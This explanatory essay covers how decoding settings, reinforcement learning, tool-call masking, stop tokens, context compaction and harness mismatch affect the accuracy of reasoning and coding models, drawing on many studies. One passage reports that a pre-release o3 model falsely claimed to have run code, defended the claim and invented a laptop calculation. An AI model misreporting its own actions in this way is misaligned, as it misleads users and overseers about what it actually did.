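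The models that held up at temperature 1.3 also fail when it rises far enough. Gemma-3-12B, which solved 92% of the GSM8K problems at 0.7, lost 84 points at 2.0. *Min-k Sampling* (Ding, Li et al., 2026) tested temperatures up to 10, where accuracy fell almost to zero with top-k, top-p and min-p but held up with min-k and top-nσ. Min-k sorts the logits and cuts at the steepest relative drop, giving extra weight to drops near the top of the list. Dividing every logit by the same temperature doesn't move that drop, so min-k keeps the same tokens at any temperature. Top-k also keeps the same tokens, but its fixed 20 may include many poor ones, and at temperature 10 the sampler picks among them almost evenly. High temperature therefore does most of its damage by letting implausible tokens into the text, and much less by making the choice among plausible tokens more random.

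Post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict general text, affects how well the model tolerates changes in temperature. Hermes-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B started from the same base model and differ only in post-training, but Hermes lost 19 points while Llama lost 38. The comparison doesn't show whether reinforcement learning or something else in post-training caused the difference. Post-training can include imitation, reinforcement learning and other methods, and La Rosa tested neither the base model nor a series of versions saved during training.

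All thirteen models also ran without a reasoning mode. La Rosa switched it off in models that had one, such as Qwen3-1.7B, 4B and 8B, but switched it on for Qwen3-8B in one small check. On 25 MMLU-Pro questions, the model's accuracy fell from 56% at temperature 0.7 to 46% at 1.3, a drop of 10 points (confidence interval 2 to 20). With reasoning off, it had lost only 2.7 points on the full 50 questions. The check is too small to be conclusive, but it is a reason not to assume that the reassuring results apply to reasoning models.

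### Lowering it

At low temperatures the sampler almost never picks an unlikely token, but reasoning models can get stuck repeating themselves. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave open reasoning models problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, at six temperatures from 0 to 1. They counted an attempt as looping if it contained the same 30-token passage at least twenty times. Every model looped at low temperatures, and looping became rarer as the temperature rose.

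Small models trained by distillation, in which a "student" learns to imitate text written by a larger "teacher", looped the most. At low temperature, a student of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its attempts, and one with 32 billion looped in 37%. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its attempts, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in 4%. A perfect copy of the teacher would loop no more than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues attribute much of the looping to imperfect learning.

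They show how this could work. Suppose that at a hard step the teacher takes the correct next step 70% of the time and restates a known fact 30% of the time. The student can't tell which of five possible next steps is correct, so the best it can do to imitate the teacher is divide the 70% evenly, giving each candidate 14%. Restating the fact is easy to learn, so it keeps its 30% and becomes the most likely action. Greedy decoding then picks it over and over, as in the earlier example of the repeated sentence. In general, if the easy action has probability *p* and the student confuses *n* hard ones, each hard action gets (1 − *p*)/*n*. Small networks trained on a path-finding puzzle with these proportions did loop at low temperatures.

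Repetition can also start without a hard step. When several next steps are equally good, small errors in the model's weights make one of them more likely than the others. The same error tends to return whenever the model faces a similar choice, so greedy decoding keeps picking the same step. Each repetition then raises the probability the model assigns to repeating the next line as well.

Raising the temperature lets the model escape loops, but it doesn't correct the bad probabilities the model learned. Even at temperatures where looping had mostly disappeared, the OpenThinker students wrote much longer solutions than their teacher. In one case, Pipis and colleagues took the text a student had written just before it began to loop and had QwQ-32B continue it greedily. QwQ-32B made substantial progress without looping.

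The student models also loop at low temperature, though they learned by imitation, which doesn't involve their own sampler. This counts against taking the looping as evidence that reinforcement learning has fitted the weights to a warmer sampler.

The same caution applies to developers' recommended settings. The download pages for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B advise users to keep the temperature high enough to avoid loops. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) lists recommended temperatures of 0.6 for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, and 1 for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. These values might match the training settings, but the wish to avoid loops is enough to explain why developers advise against greedy decoding. On 160 short puzzles about everyday situations, Arthur found that greedy decoding more often produced extremely long reasoning.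 For GPT-OSS-20B, the standard deviation in length was 2,801 tokens under greedy decoding and 224 at temperature 1. The second figure appears to be based on averages of 25 runs per puzzle, which would narrow the spread by itself.

Switching between greedy decoding and sampling often changes accuracy only slightly. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared greedy decoding with temperature 0.6 on two sets of 60 problems. Llama-3.1-8B solved 66.7% of its mathematics problems greedily and 60.0% at 0.6, a difference of four problems. A 7-billion-parameter student of DeepSeek-R1 changed in the opposite direction, solving 95.0% of a set of planning puzzles greedily and 97.2% at 0.6. The planning puzzles were also easy for that model, and loops are more common on hard problems. Among the AIME problems, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of its greedy attempts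 at the hardest and 13% at the easiest.

Temperature does little for weights that are badly damaged. Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues (2026), in *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models*, tested Qwen3 models whose weights other developers had compressed from 16 bits each to 2. With the recommended temperature of 0.6, compression cut the 32-billion-parameter model's score on 500 mathematics problems from 93% to 65%, and the 8-billion-parameter model's from 92.4% to 17.2%. They then switched the compressed models to greedy decoding:

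| Compressed model | Temperature | Accuracy | Attempts with loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 65.0% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | greedy | 60.6% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.6 | 17.2% | 90.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | greedy | 16.0% | 94.6% |

The larger model lost 28 points to compression and 4.4 to greedy decoding. For the smaller one, the sampler hardly mattered.

### How reinforcement learning leaves less to the sampler

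A temperature change has little effect at a step where the model strongly prefers one token. Entropy measures how far a model is from such a preference:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

It is zero when one token has all the probability and 1 bit when two tokens have half each. In the running example, "So", "Wait" and "But" have logits of 2, 1 and 0. Suppose training triples every logit:

| Logits | Entropy at T = 1 | Probability of "So" at T = 0.7 | At T = 1.3 |
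|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 1.20 bits | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| 6, 3, 0 | 0.30 bits | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The same change of temperature moves the probability of "So" by 17 or 18 points before the tripling and by about 8 after it.

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks tends to lower entropy in this way, often to very low levels. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) calls this entropy collapse and finds that the models' confidence also becomes a worse guide to whether they are right. Cui and colleagues (2025) link the decline to the covariance between a token's probability and its advantage, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). The reason is visible in how entropy responds to a small change Δ*z* in the logits:

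$$\Delta H \approx -\,\mathrm{Cov}_{i \sim p}\big(\log_2 p_i,\ \Delta z_i\big)$$

Entropy falls when the update raises the logits of tokens that are already likely, and rises when it raises those of unlikely tokens. With the original logits, adding 0.1 to the logit of "So" lowers the entropy by about 0.04 bits, while adding 0.1 to that of "Wait" raises it by 0.02 bits. Most tokens in a correct solution were already likely, so rewarding correct solutions mostly makes likely tokens more likely.

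An experiment in *UloRL* (2025) supports this explanation. Entropy fell gradually during ordinary training in all three models tested. When the update skipped tokens that already had a very high probability in correct solutions, entropy rose instead.

*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) cites earlier work which found that sampling at a higher temperature during training only delays the decline in entropy. One would expect this if training widens the gaps between logits to compensate for the extra randomness. But entropy also falls without a higher temperature, so the decline alone doesn't show that the weights have adapted to any particular temperature.

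Lower entropy should make a trained model less sensitive to temperature at each step, though in a long solution even small sensitivities add up. The direct test is to vary the temperature for the same model before and after reinforcement learning. *Control-Diverse Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) comes close to this by comparing a base model, the same model after ordinary GRPO training and a version trained by a modified method, at four temperatures. Lower temperatures made a single attempt more likely to succeed, while higher ones made it more likely that at least one of several attempts would. The ranking of the three versions on hard mathematics problems and coding tasks didn't change with temperature.

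If GRPO had fitted the weights closely to one temperature, a large enough change in temperature should have lowered the trained model's rank. Its rank stayed the same, which is evidence against a very tight fit. A looser fit remains possible, because the gaps in the ranking could have shrunk without changing the order. A more decisive experiment would measure how much accuracy falls on either side of the known training temperature, both before and after training.

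### A sampler in place of training

Since reinforcement learning sharpens a model's output distribution, a sampler that sharpens it might have some of the same effect without training. Karan and Du (2025) built such a sampler in *Reasoning with Sampling*. It draws whole texts with probability proportional to *p*<sup>α</sup>, where *p* is the base model's probability for the text and α is greater than 1. With α = 4, a text that was twice as likely as another becomes sixteen times as likely.

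Sampling from the power distribution differs from sampling at a temperature of 1/4, which sharpens each token choice separately. Suppose a solution can open in two ways. Opening A has a probability of 0.4 and only one possible continuation. Opening B has a probability of 0.6 but two possible continuations, so each complete text has a probability of 0.3. At temperature 1/4, the sampler compares 0.4⁴ with 0.6⁴ and picks B 84% of the time. The power distribution compares 0.4⁴ with 0.3⁴ + 0.3⁴ and picks A 61% of the time, because A leads to the single most likely text. According to later work cited in *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026), the power distribution multiplies each token's low-temperature probability by a factor that reflects how good the token's possible continuations are.

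No program can add up *p*<sup>α</sup> over every possible text, so Karan and Du use a method from statistics called Metropolis–Hastings:

1. The model writes a block of text.
2. The sampler picks a random position in everything written so far, and the model rewrites the text from there to the end of the block.
3. If the new version is likely enough compared with the old one, the sampler keeps it. Otherwise it usually goes back to the old version.
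4. After a set number of such attempts, the model moves on to the next block.

If the model rewrites at temperature 1 and α is 4, the sampler always keeps a new version that is more likely than the current one, and keeps one that is half as likely one time in eight. The sampler uses no reward or answer checker.

Karan and Du tried this on three models and compared it with GRPO. The sampler nearly matched the GRPO-trained models on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems like those in their training, and outperformed them on HumanEval, a programming test outside that training. Its attempts also varied more, so several attempts were more likely to include a correct one. A follow-up, also called *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), improves the method by restarting from positions where the model's entropy is high, since these are more likely to be decision points.

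The results are weaker on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied the original method to Qwen3-4B-Base. On 30 problems from AIME 2025, the method scored 13.75%, against 13.33% for greedy decoding and 9.58% for ordinary sampling at 0.6. On 90 problems from earlier years, it scored 10.00%, the same as ordinary sampling and slightly below greedy decoding. The share of outputs that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. Repetitive text can be very probable, so a sampler that favors probable texts will sometimes produce it. These runs used 16 blocks with ten rewrites each, which requires generating roughly 43 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling for a text of fixed length.

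Karan and Du's result could be taken to support the integration argument. Engineers can train some of the sharpening into the weights once, or have the sampler repeat it for every question. On this view, the weights and the sampler together perform one function, and the boundary between them reflects only where engineers chose to implement it.

But weights and a sampler can compensate for each other without being adapted to each other, just as a cyclist can make up for weaker legs with a lower gear. Karan and Du's sampler works with weights that nobody trained for it. When a substitute does nearly as well as the original pairing, that is evidence against co-adaptation, at least for that part of the task. However, the new sampler can only favour texts that are already probable under the base model, which was little help on the AIME problems.

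### Which changes do damage

Collapse comes mainly from settings that let implausible tokens into a long text. A temperature of 1.3 without truncation was enough to make six of La Rosa's thirteen models collapse, and 2.0 was enough for all three models tested at that temperature. Greedy decoding often makes small distilled models loop on hard problems, but in the two comparisons with temperature 0.6 it changed accuracy by less than 7 points.

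Changing the sampling settings within the usual range has little effect on accuracy. Between temperatures 0.7 and 1.0, nine of the thirteen models lost at most about three points on MMLU-Pro. Adding truncation at those temperatures did not clearly help models that were already stable, but La Rosa used too few questions to rule out a gain of up to 9 points. Changing the order in which temperature and truncation are applied changed accuracy by at most 4 points in the main set of models.

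The weights and the sampler fit each other only weakly. The sampler has to avoid improbable tokens and, for some models, be random enough to escape loops, but many samplers do both. None of these experiments shows a finished model doing best with the exact sampler used in its training and worse with close substitutes.

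## Stop tokens, length limits and tool calls inside the training episode

Changing the temperature affects which tokens the sampler picks, but the model still writes all the text. In an episode with tools, the decoder stops the model at a tool call, and the harness writes the result that the model reads next. Training in such episodes could therefore make the weights depend far more on this control code than on a particular sampler.

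### One episode with a search engine

In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen models to answer factual questions with a search engine. They prompted the model to reason first, write any search query between two markers, and write its final answer between two others. The decoder stops generation when the model writes the closing marker of a query or an answer, or the end token. After a query, the harness sends the words between the markers to the search engine and appends three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, enclosed in their own markers. Generation then resumes from the longer text. The episode ends when the model gives an answer or reaches its action limit.

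In this invented episode, the question is what year the architect of the Sydney Opera House was born. One short passage replaces the usual three.

| Text added to the context | Writer | Does the update train the model to write it? |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and question | Harness | No |
| "I need the architect's name first." Query: *Sydney Opera House architect* | Model | Yes |
| "In 1957 the Danish architect Jørn Utzon won the competition to design the opera house." | Harness | No |
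| "Now I need Utzon's date of birth." Query: *Jørn Utzon born* | Model | Yes |
| "Jørn Utzon (9 April 1918 – 29 November 2008) grew up in Denmark." | Harness | No |
| "That gives 1918." Answer: *1918* | Model | Yes |

The policy gradient has no term for a tool's output, but the learner has to enforce this itself. It runs the network over the finished text, which gives a probability for every token, including those the harness inserted. It then applies a loss mask *m<sub>t</sub>*, which is 1 for tokens the model wrote and 0 for the rest. If every token in the attempt has the same advantage *A*, the update follows

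$$\frac{A}{\sum_t m_t}\sum_t m_t\,\nabla_\theta \log q(y_t \mid c_t)$$

Suppose the model wrote 120 tokens and the search engine returned 400. Without the mask, 77% of the terms in the sum would come from Wikipedia's sentences. After a right answer, the update would make the model more likely to write those passages itself, and after a wrong answer, less likely. Jin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model both ways. Across seven tests, it answered an average of 43.1% of questions correctly when trained with the mask and 34.3% when trained without it.

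Because of the mask, the model isn't trained to produce the passages, but it still learns to read them. When the network computes the logits for "1918" in the final answer, it uses the vectors it computed for the passage about Utzon. The learner backpropagates through those computations too, so an update can change how the network processes a search result.

Training therefore gives the model practice only at its own side of a tool call. It practises writing a query, producing the closing marker that hands control to the harness, and using the result. The harness always supplies that result, so no reward ever depends on how well the model could write one itself.

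Other developers use the same mask. *R1-Searcher* (2025) masks retrieved documents because the model "is not intended to generate these documents", and *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) still excludes retrieved text from the update. In *R-Search* (2025), the model also restates the useful evidence in its own words after a search. Training masks the retrieved documents but includes the restatement, so the same fact can contribute to the update when the model writes it but not when it appears in a retrieved document.

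*ReTool* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied the same arrangement to competition mathematics, with a code interpreter in place of the search engine. Generation pauses at the marker that closes a block of code, and the harness appends the program's output or its error message. The learner masks both. Failed code doesn't end the attempt, so the model also gets practice reading error messages and fixing its code.

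### Learning when to stop

The model generates the end token and the closing marker of an answer, so training adjusts their probabilities like those of any other token. The control code enforces the limits on an episode, and the model may learn about them only through its rewards. Jin and colleagues tell the model in their prompt that it can search as many times as it wants, although the harness stops it after a fixed number of actions.

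Their reward is 1 if the text between the answer markers exactly matches the reference answer, so an episode that runs out of actions before answering earns zero. Feng and colleagues give +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, with a maximum length of 16,384 tokens. An attempt that reaches the limit without a final answer therefore earns the same −1 as a wrong answer.

After a cut-off attempt, the update lowers the logit of each token the sampler drew and raises the others in proportion to their probabilities. The sampler never drew the end token, so its logit is among those raised. It rises noticeably at the end of a paragraph, where the token's probability might have been 0.2, but hardly moves in the middle of a sentence, where that probability is almost zero. The model becomes more likely to stop early, but mainly where stopping already made sense.

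How early a model should stop depends on the token limit. Suppose it has a draft answer that is right 70% of the time, and a further check would raise this to 80%. If a short limit cuts off 20% of attempts to check before the model answers, checking succeeds 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time, so training reinforces answering at once. If a longer limit cuts off only 2%, checking succeeds about 78% of the time, and training reinforces checking. A model trained under the short limit would gain little from a longer one later, because it would tend to stop before using the extra tokens. A model trained under the longer limit would lose accuracy under the short one.

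Both teams measured how response length changed, although neither reward depends on length. In Jin and colleagues' training, responses became much shorter over the first 100 steps as the model dropped filler words. They then grew again as the model searched more often, partly because retrieved passages count towards the length. In Feng and colleagues' training, the average fell from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000. Feng and colleagues attribute this to short programs replacing long calculations by hand. Their limit of 16,384 tokens may also have contributed, since some attempts probably came close to it when the average was 10,000, but they didn't vary the limit to test this.

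A decoder can also override the model's choice of when to stop. The best-known early example is budget forcing, from *s1* by Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 questions with written-out reasoning. The model writes a marker when it finishes thinking and begins its answer. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) explains that the decoder can insert this marker early, optionally followed by "Final Answer:", to make the model give its best answer so far. The decoder can also block the marker and append "Wait" to prompt another check.

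Making the model continue raised its score on the 2024 AIME competition from 50% to 57%, or about two more problems out of 30. The model had learned when to stop by imitation, so this is not evidence about stopping habits learned through reinforcement learning. It does show that a model can stop when more thinking would still improve its answers, and that a simple rule in the decoder can recover some of that improvement.

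*Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025) trains the vector of a new token, which the decoder substitutes whenever the model tries to stop. The learned token improved accuracy more than "Wait" did where "Wait" already helped, but gave no significant benefit where "Wait" didn't help. This is a small, clear case of learned parameters adapting to a decoder's intervention.

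Forced stopping also helps to distinguish an unfinished message from a failure of reasoning. In the example with the short limit, checking succeeded 64% of the time because 20% of the attempts ended with no answer. If the decoder closed the thinking at the limit and asked for an answer, those attempts could fall back on the draft, which is right 70% of the time, and the total would rise to 78%. Most of the apparent loss would have come from the missing answer, because the model had already done the reasoning that led to the draft. The decoder can also make the ending less abrupt. In *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation* (2025), the decoder begins to favour the closing marker at about 95% of the limit and forces it only at the end.

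### Without the stop string or the tool

Suppose an operator runs the search model with a decoder that doesn't recognise the closing marker of a query. The sampler keeps drawing tokens, so the model has to generate the text that the harness supplied throughout training. It will probably write an opening marker and a plausible passage of its own, because the prompt specifies that results appear between certain markers and its earlier training included many encyclopedia articles. Reinforcement learning did nothing directly to discourage this, because the mask covered those positions.

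The network has no separate record of who wrote each token. An invented passage between the right markers enters the next step just as a retrieved one does, and the model may reason from it as if it were evidence. The weights may hold the right year for Utzon anyway, but probably not for an obscure architect. Jin and colleagues' comparison gives a rough idea of how well a model can answer from its weights alone. The same base model, trained by reinforcement learning without a search engine, answered 27.6% of the questions correctly on average, against 43.1% for the version trained and run with one.

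Such a failure would look like severe confusion, but restoring the stop string should cure it without any change to the weights. The model would still be choosing sensible queries and drawing sensible conclusions from the text in front of it. A mismatch in the format of the query would be similar. When Jin and colleagues' harness finds neither a query nor an answer in the output, it appends "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." and counts the step against the allowance. A model that put a perfectly good query between the wrong markers would lose a step each time, and could score zero without having reasoned badly. (The sentence is in the first person, so here the harness writes a line of what reads like the model's own reasoning.)

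One way to measure this kind of loss is to change only the format. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) warns that training in a single fixed harness can cause "interface overfitting". During training, the coding model's developers rename tools and rearrange their arguments and outputs while keeping what the tools do. If a model's score falls after such a change, the format is responsible, because the task and the available information are the same.

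Taking the tool away altogether removes information as well. Feng and colleagues' figures on AIME 2024 show how much a model can gain from an interpreter:

| Version of Qwen2.5-32B | Interpreter | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | No | 26.7% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on text alone | No | 40.0% |
| Imitation of solutions with code | Yes | 40.9% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning with code | Yes | 67.0% |

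Reinforcement learning added 26 points to the score of a model that already had the interpreter and had seen how to use it. By the end of training, nearly 98% of its responses contained code, and its programs were about five times as long as before. This is good evidence that the weights adapted to having an interpreter, but not that they lost the ability to work without one. Testing for that loss would require running the fully trained model without the interpreter and comparing its score with the text-only version's 40.0%. A score well below 40% would suggest that practice with the tool had displaced skills the model could otherwise have learned.

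A model that lacks a tool can also falsely claim to have used it. Transluce, a research lab that studies AI systems, tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 that could not run code. In *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (April 2025), it reported that the model often claimed to have run code and defended the claim when users questioned it. In one conversation, the model said it had done a calculation on a laptop outside the chat.

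Transluce could not inspect o3's training, so the causes it proposed for the model's false reports of running code are conjectures. One is that rewards for right answers do little to train a model to admit what it cannot do. Another is that the system deletes o3's earlier reasoning between turns, so when a user asks how it got a number, the model has no record of this and makes up a plausible account. Training with tools might also contribute, since a model used to finding program output in its context might produce something similar when none arrives. More than one of these explanations could be true. None of them implies that the message format was broken, since the model's replies were fluent and readable. The false reports also don't show that the model had become worse at reasoning, though they make its answers harder to trust.

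### Without the earlier reasoning

Many agents write out some reasoning before each tool call. Whether that reasoning is still in the context ten calls later depends on the harness and on the interface it uses to reach the model. After releasing its M2 model, the Chinese company MiniMax (2025) found that many users' programs were deleting it. A widely used interface designed by OpenAI had no way to send earlier reasoning back to the model, and some programs left it out even where the interface allowed it. MiniMax measured the cost:

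| Test | Reasoning kept | Reasoning deleted | Share of the score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 69.4 | 67.2 | 3% |
| Tau² (customer service) | 87 | 64 | 26% |
| BrowseComp (hard web searches) | 44.0 | 31.4 | 29% |
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 75.7 | 67.9 | 10% |
| xBench | 72.0 | 66.0 | 8% |

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, found a similar effect with OpenAI's coding models. According to ZenML's *Optimizing Agent Harness for OpenAI Codex Models in Production* (2025), a summary of Cursor's account, GPT-5-Codex did 30% worse on Cursor's own benchmark when the harness dropped the model's earlier reasoning. The model lost track of subgoals, made tool calls in the wrong order and repeatedly redid reasoning it had already done. OpenAI had seen a loss of only 3% for the ordinary GPT-5 on SWE-bench. Cursor concluded that Codex models depend especially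 heavily on their earlier reasoning, and set up alerts to detect when its software dropped that reasoning.

The contrast between 30% and 3% does not show that specialised training made Codex more dependent, because the two figures come from different tests. MiniMax's M2 lost 3% of its score on SWE-bench Verified and 29% on BrowseComp with the same weights. The choice of test alone can produce a gap about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5-Codex.

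The deletion leaves every remaining tool call and result well formed, so a broken format, in the narrow sense, doesn't explain these losses. The symptoms suggest that the models were missing information. A model that repeats an earlier derivation can evidently still carry it out, but it has to redo the work and may reach a different plan. A person whose notebook disappeared every few minutes would have similar trouble, whatever their training.

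Removing the earlier reasoning could lower scores further if the models had been trained only on conversations that kept it. A harness could test this by moving the earlier plan into an ordinary message, an unfamiliar position where the model could still read it. If the score recovered fully, the missing information would explain the loss, but if it recovered only partly, the model would also depend on the arrangement it was trained with. A stronger test would train a second copy of the model with its reasoning deleted between turns. If each copy then did best under its own arrangement, the weights would have co-adapted to a rule in the harness. MiniMax's and Cursor's figures cover only models that did better with the reasoning kept, as almost any solver would be expected to do.

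### Summaries written during training

A network can process only a limited length of text at once, so even a harness that keeps everything will eventually exceed the limit. The usual remedy is compaction, which replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary. Until recently, developers mostly added compaction after training, using a carefully written prompt to generate the summary. Some now include it in the training episodes.

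Composer is a coding model that Cursor trained in its own harness. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes further training on general text and code, followed by large-scale reinforcement learning. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, adds that the reinforcement learning closely imitates the real Cursor environment. When the model's context reaches a fixed length during an episode, the harness inserts a request for a summary. The model gets some space to think about what to keep, then writes a much shorter version of the context and continues from it.

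The harness determines when to summarise, but the model writes the summary, so the learner can train on it, which it could not do with a search result. Suppose a summary leaves out the name of the file with the bug, and the attempt fails forty steps later. The update can then make that summary less likely, along with everything else the model wrote in the attempt. Cursor points out that this kind of training can also use episodes much longer than the network's context limit.

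In one example from daily.dev, an early version of Composer 2 had to compile the video game Doom for an unusual type of processor. It took 170 turns and several times summarized more than 100,000 tokens in about 1,000. According to the same account, Composer's summaries caused half as much error as those from an elaborate compaction prompt and used a fifth of the tokens.

The overall gain in accuracy was smaller. Aigazine reports scores on Cursor's benchmark of 47.9 with trained summaries and 46.7 with prompted ones in a version labelled 80k, and 47.3 and 44.3 in one labelled 40k. If the labels refer to the length at which the harness asks for a summary, trained summaries helped more when the model had to summarise more often. Halving the error is consistent with gains of one to three points if summarising had lowered scores by only a few points.

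These results suggest that the weights can adapt to a harness's rule for managing memory, and that the adaptation helps a little. But they don't show how much the model depends on its own summaries. It may have learned to write better ones, which would help any model that read them. Cursor could test this by having Composer continue from another model's summary of the same length and content. A drop in accuracy would mean that Composer had come to rely on its own way of writing summaries.

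OpenAI took a similar route with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max. The *GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max System Card* (2025) describes it as the company's first model "natively trained to operate across multiple context windows" by compaction. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* reports that Codex's performance had fallen as the number of compactions in a session rose, and that its developers changed the harness to avoid summarizing summaries. A summary of a summary is usually a valid message, so the problem was probably lost content, which a better harness can preserve without changing the weights. OpenAI ran all the evaluations it reported at the release of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with compaction on. The scores therefore measure how well the model and its compaction work together, but not how much the model would lose with a different way of shortening the conversation.

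## Training in one harness and running in another

MiniMax and Cursor each ran a model with and without its earlier reasoning, using the same weights both times, and it did better with the reasoning. Any model might benefit in this way, whichever harness it was trained in. To show that training has fitted particular weights to a particular harness, researchers need to take two models trained in different harnesses and run each model in both.

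### The two-by-two test

Suppose developers train one copy of a model in harness A and another in harness B, using the same tasks and the same amount of training. They then run each copy in each harness. The four scores can form several patterns, as in these invented percentages:

| What is going on | Trained in A, run in A | Trained in A, run in B | Trained in B, run in A | Trained in B, run in B |
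|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is the better harness | 60 | 45 | 60 | 45 |
| A is the better place to train | 60 | 60 | 45 | 45 |
| Each copy fits its own harness | 60 | 45 | 45 | 60 |

In the top and bottom rows, the copy trained in A scores 60 in A and 45 in B. That 15-point drop alone can't show whether A is the better harness or the copy and A are fitted to each other. Testing the copy trained in B distinguishes the two explanations, because that copy also scores higher in A than in B if A is simply the better harness.

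One number summarises the fit. If *s*<sub>AB</sub> is the score of the copy trained in A and run in B, the fit is the average of the matched runs minus the average of the mismatched ones:

$$F = \frac{s_{AA} + s_{BB}}{2} - \frac{s_{AB} + s_{BA}}{2}$$

Every harness and every copy appears once on each side of the minus sign, so a general advantage of one harness or one copy cancels out. *F* is 0 in the first two rows of the table and 15 in the last.

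Besides a positive *F*, it is worth checking that the best score in each harness comes from the copy trained in it, because *F* can be positive even when one copy is better in both harnesses. Suppose the copy trained in A scores 40% in A and 4% in B, while the copy trained in B scores 20% in A and 2% in B. The first copy scores twice as high in both harnesses, including the one the second copy was trained in. *F* is still 9, because percentages can't fall below zero and the scores in B are so low that there is little room for a difference.

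The test also can't show whether the model was adapted to the harness or the harness to the model, because swapping harnesses gives the same result either way. To find out, one has to know what the developers adjusted.

### Two copies of one coding model

In *Orchard*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026) ran this test on software repair. They used OpenHands, a full-featured harness for coding agents, and mini-swe-agent, a harness that offers little more than a command line, file editing and a way to submit the finished work. A stronger model, MiniMax-M2.5, worked on real software problems in each harness, and they kept about 12,000 successful attempts from each. They fine-tuned one copy of a smaller model on each set and ran both copies on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 reported software faults.

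| Trained in | Run in mini-swe-agent | Run in OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent | 57.9% | 19.0% |
| OpenHands | 28.0% | 53.5% |

The two copies average 55.7% in the harness they were trained in and 23.5% in the other, a difference of 32.2 points. The choice of harness or training set alone matters much less. Mini-swe-agent scores 6.7 points higher than OpenHands when averaged over the two copies, and the copy trained in OpenHands scores 2.3 points higher than the other when averaged over the two harnesses. In each harness, the copy trained there scores much higher than the other copy.

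The starting model appears to have been Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, which was used in the surrounding experiments. Before this training, it solved 22.0% of the problems in OpenHands. The copy trained in mini-swe-agent solved 19.0% in OpenHands, 15 fewer problems out of 500, a difference that chance could easily produce. Thousands of worked examples had raised that copy's score in mini-swe-agent to 57.9% without any visible benefit in OpenHands. The copy trained in OpenHands solved 28.0% in mini-swe-agent, but it is unclear whether that was an improvement because there is no score for the untrained model in that harness.

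The same gap affects the headline result. Peng and colleagues say that their full training recipe raised the model's score by 45.5 points, from 22.0% to 67.5%, but the first figure comes from OpenHands and the second from mini-swe-agent. When both scores come from OpenHands, fine-tuning raises the score from 22.0% to 62.1%. That is still a large improvement, but a comparison that changes both the weights and the harness doesn't show how much each contributed.

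Peng and colleagues conclude that the mismatched copies had not learned general software-engineering skills, because the format of tool calls, the layout of results and the conventions of each turn were tied to the training harness. They add that the developers of Qwen3-Coder-Next, another coding model, reported similar coupling. But a low score in an unfamiliar harness could also mean that the model has the skills and can't use them there.

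Another version of the model, trained on about 107,000 attempts, supports this second reading. About 12,000 of those attempts came from OpenHands and the rest from mini-swe-agent. This version scored 62.1% in OpenHands, compared with 53.5% for the copy trained on about 12,000 OpenHands attempts alone. The extra 8.6 points presumably came from the mini-swe-agent examples. Those examples had been useless in OpenHands by themselves, but they helped once the model had also practised with the OpenHands conventions. Much of what the model learned in mini-swe-agent was therefore usable in OpenHands.

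The two-by-two test used only supervised fine-tuning, so it does not show that reinforcement learning causes weights to fit a harness. Each copy came to fit its "home" harness by imitating recorded attempts by MiniMax-M2.5, which had run in that harness. Neither copy ran in its home harness during training. A strong fit can therefore arise without the weights and control code working together while training shapes the weights, which is the idea the integration argument relies on.

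Peng and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, running the attempts only in mini-swe-agent. This raised the score of the version trained on 107,000 attempts from 64.3% to 67.5% in that harness. They report no OpenHands score after this training, so we can't tell whether it fitted the model more closely to mini-swe-agent.

### Losses in an unfamiliar harness

Outside models give a rougher comparison, since they differ in much more than their training harness. Peng and colleagues compared their fine-tuned model, Orchard-SWE, with two open coding models from other teams. They added a third harness, Kimi-CLI, which none of the three teams had used to collect training data. Scores are again for SWE-bench Verified:

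| Model | OpenHands | mini-swe-agent | Kimi-CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-SWE | 64.0% | malformed calls | malformed calls |
| OpenSWE-32B | 62.4% | 54.9% | 3.6% |
| Orchard-SWE | 62.1% | 64.3% | 45.0% |

In the familiar harness the three models look interchangeable. (The OpenHands scores of the first two come from their own developers, and another table in the same work lists OpenSWE-32B's 62.4% under a different harness, SWE-agent. The fall to 3.6% is dramatic either way.)

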